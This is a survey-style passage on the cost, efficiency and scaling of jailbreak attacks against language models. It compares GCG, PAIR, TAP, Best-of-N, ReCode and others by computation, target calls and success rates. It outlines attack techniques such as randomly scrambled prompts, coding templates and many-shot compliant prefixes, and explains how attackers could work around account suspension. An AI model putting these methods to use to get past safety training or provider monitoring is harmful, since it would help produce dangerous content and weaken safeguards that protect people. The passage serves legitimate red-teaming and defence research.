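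All three attacks cost little money. Suppose a rented chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. The GCG search then takes an hour and costs $2, and the PAIR run with three small models takes eight seconds and costs half a cent. The red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study needed about 14 minutes for each successful attack on RR, the model with circuit breakers. At $50 an hour, each success cost about $12, not counting failed attempts. The human attack is the most expensive of the three, but the $2 for GCG pays for one search whether or not it succeeds, and default GCG almost always failed on RR.

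### Attacks at equal computation

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of attack by computation: optimization, prompts that a model refines, sampling followed by selection, and genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine earlier prompts. They fitted each with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form this is

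success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−computation / scale)).

The ceiling is the level an attack approaches however long it runs, and the scale determines how soon it gets close.

Prompt-based attacks tended to be the most efficient. Wang and colleagues also compared updates that started from the same state, and prompt-based attacks again made better progress. Their advantage therefore seems to come partly from better updates, as well as from using less compute per update. Misinformation was usually easier to elicit than other kinds of harmful content.

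Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with GCG, PAIR and a template attack that picks at random from eight known ways to disguise a request, such as role-play or encoded text. They measured how much computation each attack had used, on average, by the time it had succeeded on half of 200 HarmBench requests. The table gives their results, in trillions of operations, for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

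| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the computation needed rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for the templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model against gradient attacks but does little against templates that need little computation. However, much of the difference arises because nearly all of GCG's computation runs through the target, so a model 14 times as large makes each step take up to 14 times as much computation even if it is no harder to break. The template attack uses part of its computation on a judge that stays the same size.

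Success rates are better evidence of resistance. After ten steps, GCG's success rate was 99% on the smallest model and 73% on the largest, while the templates' rate dropped only from 99% to 94%. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which mainly studied classification tasks, likewise found that larger models aren't necessarily more robust without safety training, and that attacks succeed more often when they use more computation.

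The GCG runs were also very short. Each tried 1,280 strings (ten steps of 128 candidates), half a percent of the usual number. One step on the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 180 trillion operations, so half of the requests succeeded after roughly two steps. That is too few to search far from the starting row of exclamation marks. Probably either many of those requests needed little or no attack, or the judge counted too many responses as successes. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the computation needed to break a difficult request.

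An extra round of safety training on Qwen3 4B lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language attacks and so didn't cover the strings GCG finds.

An attacker can save computation by searching on a small substitute model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized suffixes on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and used them on Qwen3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests. Using the substitute limited the attack, and a longer search would probably not have helped, because success levelled off early.

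### Attacks at equal access to the target

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue that attacks on closed models should get the same number of calls to the target model, because every such attack needs these calls, anyone can count them, and providers limit them. Their protocol counts one call for every reply the target generates, including refusals and replies from warm-up rounds, and stops at the first success. It counts calls to the attacker model separately.

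He et al. ran 11 gradient-free attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, allowing up to 100 calls per request. Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of a request. CodeAttack hides the request in one of eight handmade programming templates. ReNeLLM has a model reword the request, then places it in a scenario.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Average of five models | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
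| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |

The ranking depends on the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which relies on reasoning, led best-of-N, which relies on volume, by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

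Random changes beat PAIR and TAP on average, but this probably overstates the benefit of volume because the attacker model was Qwen2.5 7B, which is weak against targets such as GPT-4o. A stronger attacker would probably have raised the scores of PAIR and TAP without affecting best-of-N. ReNeLLM's 3.9 calls also understate its work, because it may have to reword a request several times before its own filter lets the prompt through to the target.

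Best-of-N did much worse in a second test, which used newer models, a stricter judge and only 20 calls. It succeeded on 7% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 50% for TAP. The best attack in that test was ReCode, which He and colleagues built by combining parts of the others. For each attempt, a model rewords the request once, and a program then adds random character changes and a coding template. ReCode succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5. The random changes helped, but they depended on the request being well disguised. ReCode's success rate fell to 63% without the random changes, 49% without the template, and 5% without the rewording, though that last test also used only five prompts per request.

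### Best-of-N attacks

Best-of-N comes closest to isolating the effect of more attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues randomly scramble letters, switch capitals and alter characters in a harmful request, keeping it readable. They send each version to the target model and stop when a judge finds a harmful reply. No attempt uses earlier replies.

With up to 10,000 versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only 100 versions, it succeeded on 50% and 41%. Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand and counted answers that gave relevant but incomplete information as successes. They put the cost of the 100-version attack on GPT-4o at $9. The usual price of a short reply suggests that this covers all 159 requests, in which case each success cost about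 11 cents.

Best-of-N also broke RR on 52% of requests. Li and colleagues' experienced red-teamers had broken the same model on 51.7% of requests through conversation. The studies used different selections of HarmBench requests and different standards of success, so the two figures are this close partly by luck. Even so, thousands of random misspellings did about as well as skilled people against a defence that had stopped most automated attacks at their default settings.

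With 500 attempts per request, randomly altered prompts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones on three leading models. But Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in the changes that worked, and resending a successful prompt produced another harmful reply only about 30% of the time. The attack seems to work by trying many variations rather than by finding a reliable wording.

The gains from more attempts are smaller when success is judged strictly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unaltered requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when a program checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter model judge and 42% in an informal check by hand.

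Better prompts reduce the number of attempts an attack needs. Hughes and colleagues began each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of invented examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. Best-of-N needed 274 attempts to reach a 74% success rate with this prefix and about 6,000 without it. The prefix alone worked on 6.3% of requests.

PAIR also relies on repetition more than its design suggests. *LIAR* (2024) attributes most of PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 to sampling many first prompts, before any refinement. This agrees with the early successes Chao and colleagues observed.

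Gradient attackers can also benefit from sampling more replies. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), one optimization step can take up to 100 times as much computation as generating one more 256-token reply. Attackers who stopped the search early and sampled 100 to 200 replies could match the harmfulness of the standard attack with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

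### How success grows with repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All k independent attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The chance that all attempts fail falls exponentially, with every further 300 attempts cutting it to about a twentieth.

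A set of requests behaves differently, because p varies between them. In the invented example below, p averages 1% in both columns. In the mixed set, p is 1.99% for half of the requests and 0.01% for the other half.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 300 | 95% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 100% | 98% |

In the mixed set, attacks on the easy requests succeed early, and the rest take about 200 times as many attempts. Going from 300 attempts to 3,000 adds only 12 points to the success rate.

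Hughes and colleagues found a similar slowdown. Their results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b depend on the model. When most requests have already succeeded, the left side is close to the share still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by about the same factor. From the first 1,000 attempts on text models, the law predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

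*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that each request follows the exponential formula, but the average follows a power law if enough requests have a p very close to zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than a power law. This supports the explanation, because Best-of-N broke every request on that model within the budget, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

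In a separate paper from SEMA, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N this gives

share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n / N)^α,

where α is small if many requests have a p near zero. With α at 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by 60%. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 points for a method that takes each request's observed success rate as its true p.

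Attacks also differ in how much repeated attempts raise their success rate. On GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse than ADV-LLM, the model trained to write suffixes, on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

A Beta curve doesn't fit every attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on almost every attempt, while a large share failed all 100 attempts. Fitting these results required adding a group of requests with a p of exactly zero. If such requests exist, the success rate levels off below 100% however many attempts an attacker makes. However, 100 failures aren't enough to distinguish a p of zero from one of 0.1%.

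Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report two regimes. Without an adversarial suffix, or with a weak one, the unbroken share falls as a power of the number of attempts k. With a strong suffix it falls much faster, roughly as

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The exponential factor appears when the suffix gives even the hardest request some minimum chance of success. If that minimum is 1%, μ is about 0.01. In the experiments, Llama 3.2 3B showed the faster fall, while a stronger GPT model still followed the power law under attack.

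Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both regimes. In tests on small open models, the exponent of the supposed power law kept rising, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after hundreds. Biroli attributes the exponential regime to the limited size of the test sets. Once only the hardest request is left, the curve follows the exponential formula that always holds for a single request. Smaller random subsets of the 400 requests switched to exponential growth sooner, which is good evidence for this explanation on Biroli's own data. This result doesn't rule out that a strong suffix also raises the minimum chance, as Halder and colleagues propose.

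Forecasts far beyond the measured range are therefore risky. Biroli's data also depend heavily on the judge. In a blind check of one model's replies, human reviewers found that only 14% of those the main judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench judge had flagged. The two judges produced curves of similar shape but different success rates.

### What a matched budget leaves out

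Two attacks that use the same amount of computation can require different access to the target. GCG requires the model's weights, and an attacker can't obtain weights that a company keeps secret by using more computation. An attacker who has the weights can run all 256,000 trials in private, so counting them as calls to the target would overstate the risk of being caught.

Budgets also leave out the work of inventing the method. CodeAttack uses at most eight calls because people had already found eight templates that work, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't count that effort. *Claudini* gave every optimizer the same amount of computation when comparing them. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the optimizers its AI agents developed succeeded up to 80% of the time against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model for classifying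 harmful content, while existing methods reached at most 50%. That budget covers running the finished attack, but not the agents' research or the years of human work in the library they started from. An attacker who reuses a published method doesn't have to repeat that work.

Finally, failed attempts can reveal an attacker to the provider, which can send warnings, restrict access or suspend accounts. Suppose a provider closes an account after 20 refused requests. An attack that works 1% of the time then has an 18% chance of succeeding before the account closes, so an attacker would need five or six accounts on average for one success. An attack that works 30% of the time has a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. With unlimited attempts, both would eventually succeed, so the success rate per attempt matters far more under monitoring than in a test that never closes an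 account.
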